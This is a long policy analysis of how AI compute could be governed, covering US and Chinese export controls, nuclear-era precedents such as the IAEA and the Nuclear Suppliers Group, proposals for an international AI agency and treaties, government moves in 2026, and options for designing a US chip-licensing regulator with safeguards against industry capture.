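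In May 2020 the US government extended the rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although neither company is American. Defying the rule would have put TSMC's supply of American machines, spare parts and software at risk.

Allies have more say if they control something the United States needs. Under American pressure, Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's older machines that September. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. A government with strict controls of its own can therefore keep deciding which exports to license, at least until Washington wants stricter controls, as the Dutch found with the MATCH Act.

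China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. It has few advanced chips to withhold, so the draft mostly covers models and know-how. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights and source code of models that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers set by training) or rank in the world's top ten on certain measures. They would also need a licence for some chip designs and for technology that links clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Published technology would be exempt, and foreigners could still use a restricted model over the internet, but installing it on a foreign company's servers would count as an export.

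No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and only four had passed 2 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The top-ten test gives officials the most discretion, because the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as how often people use it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

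China also wants its controls to apply to companies that move abroad. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk explains that a similar sale would need an export licence under the draft. A month after publishing the draft, China's commerce ministry complained that the new American rule on rented chips undermined market rules, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

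A company in Brazil might soon depend on an American licence for its chips and a Chinese licence for the model it runs on them, and neither government has to consult Brazil.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) sorted countries by the chips in the public cloud centres within their borders. "Compute North" has chips suited to training advanced models, "Compute South" has chips better suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Desert" has no AI chips in public clouds. According to the summary of their results in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), only 39 countries hosted a public cloud region, and 30 of those offered GPUs, which leaves about 160 of the UN's 193 members in Compute Desert. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs.

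The study counted regions rather than chips and left out private clusters and national supercomputers. Epoch AI's data on large clusters show a more unequal distribution, with the United States holding about three-quarters of total performance, China about 15%, and all other countries roughly a tenth.

Hosting chips gives a country little control over them. Malaysia has large data centres, but American companies supply the chips and BIS decides who may rent many of them. The Netherlands has far more influence through ASML than through any cluster it hosts. Most countries have neither chips nor a place in the supply chain, yet an AI-enabled cyberattack can still reach them. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

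### The plan to control every uranium mine

Governments faced an even more unequal situation in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on international control, and David Lilienthal led its advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report concluded that inspection alone would fail if each country ran its own enrichment plants, because inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful plant was secretly serving a weapons programme.

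The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Any country caught enriching uranium on its own would be in breach, whatever its purpose. The authority would also do research, because its designers thought a body that only did policing would not attract good scientists. They planned to spread its plants around the world, so that a country that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a large lead.

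The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan stalled because it could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

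Stalin was already building a bomb, so perhaps no plan would have succeeded. But the Soviet Union also had a real reason to insist on a veto. American allies held most of the votes, and Soviet diplomats could see that a body without vetoes would usually decide against them. China would have the same reason to reject a compute agency that decided by majority vote if American allies held the majority.

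Baruch's changes also suggest how an industry can influence an international plan before any agency exists. His team included Fred Searls, an executive of the mining company Newmont, and Baruch's proposal replaced outright ownership of the mines with a vaguer "dominion" over uranium supplies. That suited mining companies, but there were also practical objections to ownership, since many mines produce uranium alongside gold or other metals.

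### An agency that promotes and inspects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of President Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal for an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. It opened in 1957 to spread the technology and check that nobody used its help for military purposes. Countries accepted inspections in exchange for the help. India and others still objected that inspections would fall on countries that needed assistance and spare those that already had nuclear weapons.

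The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it handled that combination badly. The IAEA has a milder conflict because it doesn't license reactors, but it does assist countries it must also inspect. The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2009 that the agency had given Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria about $55 million in technical help over eleven years, though that doesn't show that any of the money helped a weapons programme.

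The IAEA's board has 35 members with one vote each and no vetoes. About a third of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the other members of the agency elect the rest. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The board can cut off assistance, but serious sanctions need the approval of the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party to the treaty must accept inspections of all its nuclear material, while those five choose whether and where to accept them.

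Most countries nevertheless joined, because they got access to peaceful technology and a promise of eventual disarmament in return. Belfield considers the IAEA a success and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Its worst failure was in Iraq, where inspectors before 1991 checked the material Iraq had declared while secret work went on in other buildings at the same site. An agency that visited only declared clusters could miss hidden ones in the same way.

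### The suppliers' club

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London to agree on common export rules. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members. It has no treaty or inspectors, and members apply its rules through their own laws. The group decides by consensus, so every member has a veto.

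Members have equal votes, but that veto is more useful to powerful members than to weaker ones. In 2008 the United States wanted to sell nuclear technology to India, which had never joined the NPT, and asked the group for an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted, then gave way under heavy American pressure. When India later applied to join the group, China blocked it and still does.

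### Proposals for compute

Belfield wants to copy both the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries enforce them, and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, producer countries would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to any state the agency found non-compliant.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers advanced AI an existential danger, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, and would allow only members to own or operate chips that might lead to such AI if unsupervised. Chip-producing states could also form a group like the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

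| Proposal | Members | Inspection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Probably US allies, at least at first | Remote monitoring, then visits to the largest clusters | Loss of certification |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip producers and compliant buyers | A chip registry and random audits | No more advanced chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Open to all, but unworkable without the US and China | Supervision of even small clusters | "Reasonable measures", including against non-members |
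| Producers' club | The US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Each member's own export officials | Joint refusal to sell |

Belfield's registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Inspectors could check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment, so they wouldn't need to see a company's models.

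The threat to withhold chips should work fairly well because old chips fall behind so quickly. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's compute when its supply is cut off, and the world's total doubles every year. After three years the country has 1.25%. But the countries most vulnerable to the threat are the least able to train the largest models, and the threat is weakest against the two countries that matter most. The United States designs most of the chips, so other countries seem unlikely to refuse to supply it, and China is building its own supply chain.

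Powerful members could also make exceptions. In 2024 Belfield expected the United Arab Emirates to resent a rule that made its chip imports depend on safety regulation. In 2026 BIS granted the Emirati government an exemption on grounds other than safety regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement would require the United States to give up such bargains.

MIRI's treaty would have to cover far more sites. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put any cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster limit leaves a wide margin in case algorithms improve or several small clusters work together. But universities and small companies own clusters of that size, and inspectors would have to keep track of them all.

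The treaty's members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop development in countries that never signed. That wording could cover anything from trade sanctions to sabotage. The drafters defend going beyond the NPT because they think a single breakout anywhere would be a catastrophe. A country that doesn't share that belief would see a few powerful states claiming the right to police it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no government adopted it.

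A producers' club is the easiest to set up, and it has a Cold War precedent. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which decided by consensus and had no treaty. It depended on honest licensing in every member country. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary lied to Japanese officials and sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, and CoCom found out only years later.

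If the five producers had to agree by consensus, the Netherlands could protect ASML and South Korea could protect its memory makers, so the club would probably adopt whatever controls hurt its own companies least. Buyers would have no vote. But a club could include Taiwan, which would be difficult for a UN agency because China objects to Taiwanese membership. The IAEA works around this by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under agreements that involve the United States.

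### Trust, inspection and entrenched advantage

Arms control has never required much trust, though many people doubt that the United States and China have enough of it for any of this. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 and checked each other by satellite, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted extensive on-site inspections after refusing them for decades. Those agreements came when neither side expected to win the arms race outright. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

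Inspection is a more technical problem. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are the least developed. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who is trying to hide something. If the software wrongly flagged even 5% of harmless jobs, inspectors who checked 10,000 of them would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

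Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also limit its cables so that, for example, chips in groups of 128 have fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

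In their MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart admit that most of the methods they describe need years of work, and they assume that governments badly want an agreement, which companies may not. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. The convention still has no inspectors. AI labs could make the same argument about their models, so industry pressure could block an agreement on inspections even if governments were willing.

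The third worry, that international control would lock in the advantage of chip producers, is the hardest to answer. Belfield replies that American controls already affect the whole world, and that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least tell excluded countries what they must do to get chips. That would be an improvement if the standards concerned safety and producers followed them too. Otherwise, producers could keep raising the standards to protect their lead. Gomes adds that countries with no approved route to AI may turn to smuggled chips or unsupervised models, so restriction alone could make misuse harder to detect.

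Buyers could also get half the votes. The International Coffee Agreement gives exporting and importing countries 1,000 votes each, and major decisions need a majority on both sides. A compute agency with that rule could not tighten access without a majority of the buyers' votes. But producers would have to accept the rule, and they already control the chips without it.

### What governments did in 2026

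At the AI summit in India in February, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration calling for wider access to AI resources. Its main arrangements were voluntary, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway went further and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and lists the first 22 signatories. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). By November, 32 countries had signed.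 Of the five main chip-producing states, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories, so most of the countries whose cooperation would give such a body power over chips were missing.

A few days later, the United States and China separately agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would compare methods for testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. A warning channel is useful in a crisis, but it doesn't give either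 country a say over the other's clusters.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call. Signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, publication of results that aren't sensitive, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build ways to shut their systems down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Bessent attended for his department, but the United States did not sign. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the first signatories, six countries and ten companies. None of the companies is mainly a chipmaker, and Microsoft was the only one of the five biggest owners of AI compute to sign.

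Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. There was no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to get countries to agree to it.

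Guterres also wants a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity. He is seeking about $3 billion to start it, roughly what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX for one month of computing in 2027. No donor has publicly offered money.

In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a condition would put pressure on companies even in countries that don't control any chips. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants her government to control an off-switch for any AI system it buys. An AI lab could easily give up sales in a country of fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it much harder to give up the European Union, with about 450 million. Countries without chips would therefore have more influence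 if they set such conditions together.

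## Choosing and designing a compute regulator

American licences determine where most advanced AI chips go, so how the United States organises its regulator affects buyers everywhere. Congress could give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more money, move its work elsewhere or create a new body. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills, two of which would take some decisions away from BIS.

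### Keep BIS, move it or divide its power

Better funding for BIS could bring the fastest improvement, because the bureau already has the legal powers, the records and the officers abroad. Its computer systems are an obvious place to start. A House bill of August 2025 would spend $25 million a year until 2029 on systems that combine trade data and flag shell companies, according to CyberScoop's *House lawmakers seek better tech for Commerce in fight against foreign powers*. The annual sum is about 13% of the bureau's 2025 budget. But more money wouldn't change who runs the bureau. If former officials are right that managers stopped good cases, the same managers could have stopped cases brought by extra investigators too.

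Moving licensing to the State or Defense Department would take it away from the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports. Congress tried this with commercial satellites in 1998, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. It reclassified the satellites as munitions, which put the State Department in charge of licensing them. A former congressman who voted for the change writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. Most commercial satellites did not return to Commerce's control until 2014.

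The former congressman is arguing against new chip controls, and foreign satellite makers might have caught up anyway. Still, a department that gains nothing from exports has little reason to approve them, so it would probably refuse too many. Chip buyers also have a growing alternative in Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the same article.

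Another option is to let several departments overrule one another. At present, the Commerce official who chairs the Operating Committee can approve a licence that the other three departments oppose, unless one of them appeals. If the committee voted instead, a company would have to persuade three of the four departments. Voting would probably cause delays, since any two departments could block a sale, perhaps for reasons unrelated to security. It also wouldn't restrain a president who told all four how to vote.

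*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes dividing the work by task, as a hypothesis to test. BIS would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and incidents, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would evaluate them. Neither can currently force a company to report. The split would give BIS access to engineers, but it wouldn't provide a check on the commerce secretary because both bodies belong to the Commerce Department.

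### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulators from political pressure by creating commissions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their members came from both parties and served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for a few specified failings. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down those limits on removal for the Federal Trade Commission.

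In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he could. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses it must answer to him. A 1935 case, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause, on the theory that the FTC acted more like a court or a legislature, and the court overruled what remained of that precedent.

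A compute commission would almost certainly fall under the new rule. The court treated it as executive power to write binding rules, decide cases against companies or sue them, and a commission that licensed chips and fined smugglers would do at least some of these. On the same day, the court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new chip regulator would lack.

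Congress can still make a commission harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to approve a licence. If the president fires the two minority members, the other three can't approve any licences. A president who wants chip sales therefore has a reason to keep at least one minority member.

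The same rule would harm enforcement, because deadlock helps smugglers. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes out of six to act, and for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020 it had too few members to punish anyone. A chip commission could avoid this by requiring four votes to grant a licence but only two to open an investigation.

Full independence may still be possible for a body that only finds facts. The court said that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that treated gathering information as work Congress could give its own committees. A board that investigated licensing and published its findings, but issued no licences or fines, could probably have members who are protected from removal. The board couldn't reverse BIS's bad decisions, but its published findings would make them harder to hide.

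### A new department, private auditors or no special regulator

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to the magazine Reason, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would also outlaw AI far beyond human ability and pause advanced AI development. A new department could concentrate on AI and oversee clusters inside the United States, which export licensing doesn't cover, and a single secretary would be responsible if the department failed.

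However, the president could fire that secretary at will, and new departments take years to work well. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with staff from 22 agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) added the merger to its list of high-risk programmes that year, and parts of the department's management were still on the list two decades later. AI companies would have many chances to supply experts and ideas to a new department in its early years. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for AI laws, but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president.

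In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes private regulatory bodies that the government would license and supervise. An AI developer could choose one to check that it met a high standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from certain lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused its models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several competing bodies could try different methods. Having several bodies would also mean that lobbyists had no single agency to win over.

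Developers might choose the most lenient body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-recognised agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that some safeguards work. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

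Ball's plan covers the development of AI software, so another body would have to license chip exports. But the Gujarat method would suit audits of data centres, because inspectors can count chips just as auditors can measure smoke.

The last option is to have no special regulator. This would leave no dedicated agency to capture, and competition law, fraud law and ordinary lawsuits already apply to AI companies. But lawsuits depend on victims knowing who caused the harm, and people hurt by a weapon designed on smuggled chips would rarely know that. Ball argues that policing only harmful uses of AI would be insufficient, even if Congress designed the rules well. Unless the United States gave up all chip controls, some official would still have to decide who gets a licence.

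### The bills before Congress

The current Congress may make some of these choices before the new one takes office. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators agreed in early December to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking, to the annual defence bill. They had made few changes but had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

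| Bill | Change in who decides | Status in early December 2026 | Where companies would lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress reviews licences for China before BIS issues them | Agreed for the defence bill | Congressional committees, and the officials who define a banned chip |
| MATCH Act | Congress itself names restricted companies and machines | Agreed for the defence bill | Congress while it writes the text, then allied governments |
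| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could license rented compute directly | The House has passed it | BIS, with cloud companies more heavily involved |
| Cramer and Kim bill | New technical committees would advise BIS | Introduced in June 2026 | Appointments to the committees |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A new department would oversee AI | Introduced in September 2026 | The department's leaders and the White House |

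The AI OVERWATCH Act would make BIS send each proposed licence for China and certain other countries to two congressional committees 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. BIS would have to name the buyer, the chips and the conditions, and certify that the buyer won't help its country's military. Under the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, compares this with the review Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

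The arms-sale record suggests the block would be weak. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them all and the Senate failed to override him. From January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

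The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, requires the same wait but doesn't mention a joint resolution. The difference matters little, because Congress can always pass a law blocking a sale. The notice is probably more useful, since lawmakers have often won changes to arms sales by objecting privately before a formal vote.

The bill's ban would have a larger effect. Under the House text, BIS would have to refuse China any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, or of 4,800 or more if the chip first went on sale after 1 January 2026. An H200 could still go through the review, but a B200 could not. The bill would also cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers, including those for whatever remains of the 879,000 chips BIS approved in 2026.

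Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent, while Eastland says it would last at least 18 months. They may differ because the House text sets no end date but would let BIS change the definition of a banned chip after two years. That change would require a majority vote of the Operating Committee, so chipmakers would have to lobby several departments rather than Commerce alone.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that Representative Darrell Issa, who voted "present", warned that "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted the review to take place at the start of an application so that it wouldn't delay production. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill. The Korea Times reports that by November the White House had added its own provisions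 on overseas data centres.

Companies can still lobby Congress if it takes over these decisions, but a large lobbying campaign is easier to notice than a phone call to one under secretary. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that in 2025 Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the senator's GAIN AI Act.

The MATCH Act would leave less to officials' judgement. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the act names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and automatically covers their subsidiaries. It would also ban sales of certain lithography machines to China. Relaxing these rules would take another act of Congress, so a company couldn't win an exception from a friendly official, but an outdated or mistaken rule would be just as hard to remove.

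Companies therefore have the most to gain while Congress is still writing the text. In April the sponsors dropped a ban on one type of etching machine, a market that Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate. Negotiators later replaced a ban on servicing some machines in China with a licence requirement, which restores some of officials' discretion. Industry opposition may have caused both changes, although there were also practical arguments for them.

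According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled chips when the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That would settle much of the legal doubt about the November rule on rented chips. But it would give BIS more to decide, and every large cloud company would have a reason to lobby BIS about which uses count as a serious threat.

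A bill from Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim would strengthen BIS itself by raising its funding and creating technical committees to review controls on chips, AI and other technologies. Committee members would sign non-disclosure agreements and serve no more than three years (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). The short terms would stop one company's expert from advising for a decade. The agreements would protect trade secrets, but they could also prevent outsiders from learning that a chipmaker's employee had argued for a looser limit. Publishing each member's employer and the committees' final advice would reduce that problem.

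### One licence under three regulators

Suppose a year-old cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy 100,000 H200s. It belongs to a Singaporean holding company, which is owned by a Cayman Islands fund that doesn't name its investors. One customer has paid for most of the hardware in advance. The sale needs a licence because BIS has required one for Malaysia and four other countries since November 2026, however the chips will be used, and this buyer can't claim the exemption for American-owned companies. The separate limit on remote access could also matter, because the chips total almost 1.6 billion TPP and renting just 1% of them to Chinese companies would exceed the 12 million allowed.

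The table compares a better-funded BIS, a vote among the four departments and an independent commission. The commission's procedure, which is only an illustration, allows 30 days for staff to check the application, 30 for public comments and 60 for a hearing and a vote.

| | Better-funded BIS | Vote of four departments | Independent commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce official in the chair | At least three of the four departments | At least four of five commissioners |
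| What they know | The exporter's answers, company records and trade data | The same, plus other departments' intelligence, with a vote to back it up | The same company records, plus what the public sends in |
| Who can object | The other three departments | Any department, and two can block | Anyone, including competitors and journalists |
| How long it takes | 39 days if nobody disagrees, up to 90 with appeals | The same, if everyone keeps to the deadlines | 120 days |

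Under the first design, BIS learns from company records that the parent is Singaporean, but it can't find out who the Cayman fund's investors are, even though its officers can inspect the building. If Defense suspects that some of the money is Chinese, the chair can approve the sale anyway, and Defense then has five days to appeal. BIS can also pause the 90-day limit by asking the exporter for more information, so the review may take a year.

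The AI OVERWATCH Act might not help in this case, because BIS would have to notify Congress only if the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in China or another listed country. If BIS can't find out who controls the fund and treats the parent as a Cayman company, it wouldn't have to notify Congress. The review could therefore miss the buyers who are best at hiding their owners.

Now suppose the four departments vote. Commerce and Energy support the sale, while Defense and State oppose it because of an intelligence report on the fund. Two votes aren't a majority, so the committee issues no licence. The company's best hope is to win over Defense or State, or to persuade the White House to step in.

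The commission would publish the buyer's name and known owners, so a competitor or a reporter in Singapore might recognise the fund. It would also receive objections from competitors who want the chips themselves. Unless the law gave it access to intelligence, it might never see the report that worried Defense.

At $2.35 an hour, the rent for an H100 in 2026, 100,000 chips bring in $5.6 million a day. The commission's extra 30 days would therefore cost the buyer about $169 million in lost rent, nearly as much as BIS's entire 2025 budget. Nvidia would lose far less during a shortage, because it could sell the chips to someone else.

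For a buyer like this, who bears the burden of proof matters more than who decides. Any of the three designs could let the sale through if the regulator has to prove that Chinese investors control the fund. If the company instead has to identify its owners before its application is considered, an honest buyer can do so within days, while a dishonest one has to commit a crime by lying in writing. The November rule already works a little like this for data centre customers.

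### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Most safeguards against capture could fit any of these regulators. Researchers have properly tested only a few of these safeguards. The evidence for the rest comes mainly from individual agencies.

Separating the promotion of an industry from enforcement removes an obvious conflict of interest. The histories of nuclear and aviation regulation suggest that this helps less than reformers hope, because old attitudes and dependence on the industry survive. For chips, Congress could move the export promotion programme out of Commerce and leave the licensing staff where they are, which would avoid years of reorganisation.

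Secure funding makes it harder for an industry's allies in Congress to cut off its regulator's money, but the regulator's own head can still decline to request it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head requested no money for the next quarter, and that July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

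The case for in-house engineers rests mostly on problems that arose without them, as in offshore oil and at the Federal Aviation Administration. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, much less than AI companies pay experienced engineers, so a compute regulator would need special permission to pay more. Borrowing staff from CAISI would be quicker.

Publishing licences helps outsiders notice problems, as the release of the China approvals did. BIS could publish each licence after six months, when the details would be worth less to competitors. It could disclose its meetings with companies sooner. The Federal Communications Commission generally makes companies file a summary within two business days of lobbying it on a pending rule. Such disclosure makes influence easier to trace, but there is little evidence that it reduces that influence.

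Public comments can also bring in outside information, though BIS isn't required to seek them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Comments can therefore give a regulator evidence that it wouldn't get from industry. But the study didn't measure the comments' influence, and earlier research it reviews found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules.

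Cooling-off periods delay officials' moves into the industry they regulated. Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners, who work in the Commerce Department as export licensing officers do, granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Approving a patent is a little like approving an export licence, so longer bans for licensing officers seem sensible. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined firms defending its targets had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. Long bans would also make it harder to hire engineers.

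Inspectors general have a good record of exposing misconduct, including the gifts that offshore inspectors accepted from oil companies. But they usually investigate after the damage is done, so the GAO should also audit a compute regulator regularly. Unlike an inspector general, the head of the GAO can't be dismissed by the president.

Giving outsiders the right to sue can force an agency to do its job. In 1971 environmental campaigners won a case over the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to start examining the environmental effects of reactors properly. The ruling also delayed reactor licences for more than a year.

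Congress has recently moved the other way for data centres and other projects. A law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026 limits who can sue over environmental reviews and makes it harder for courts to stop construction, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. It also lets applicants sue if they believe discriminatory policies are delaying their permits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). If chip law gave only exporters a similar right, BIS could be sued for delaying a licence but not for approving one carelessly.

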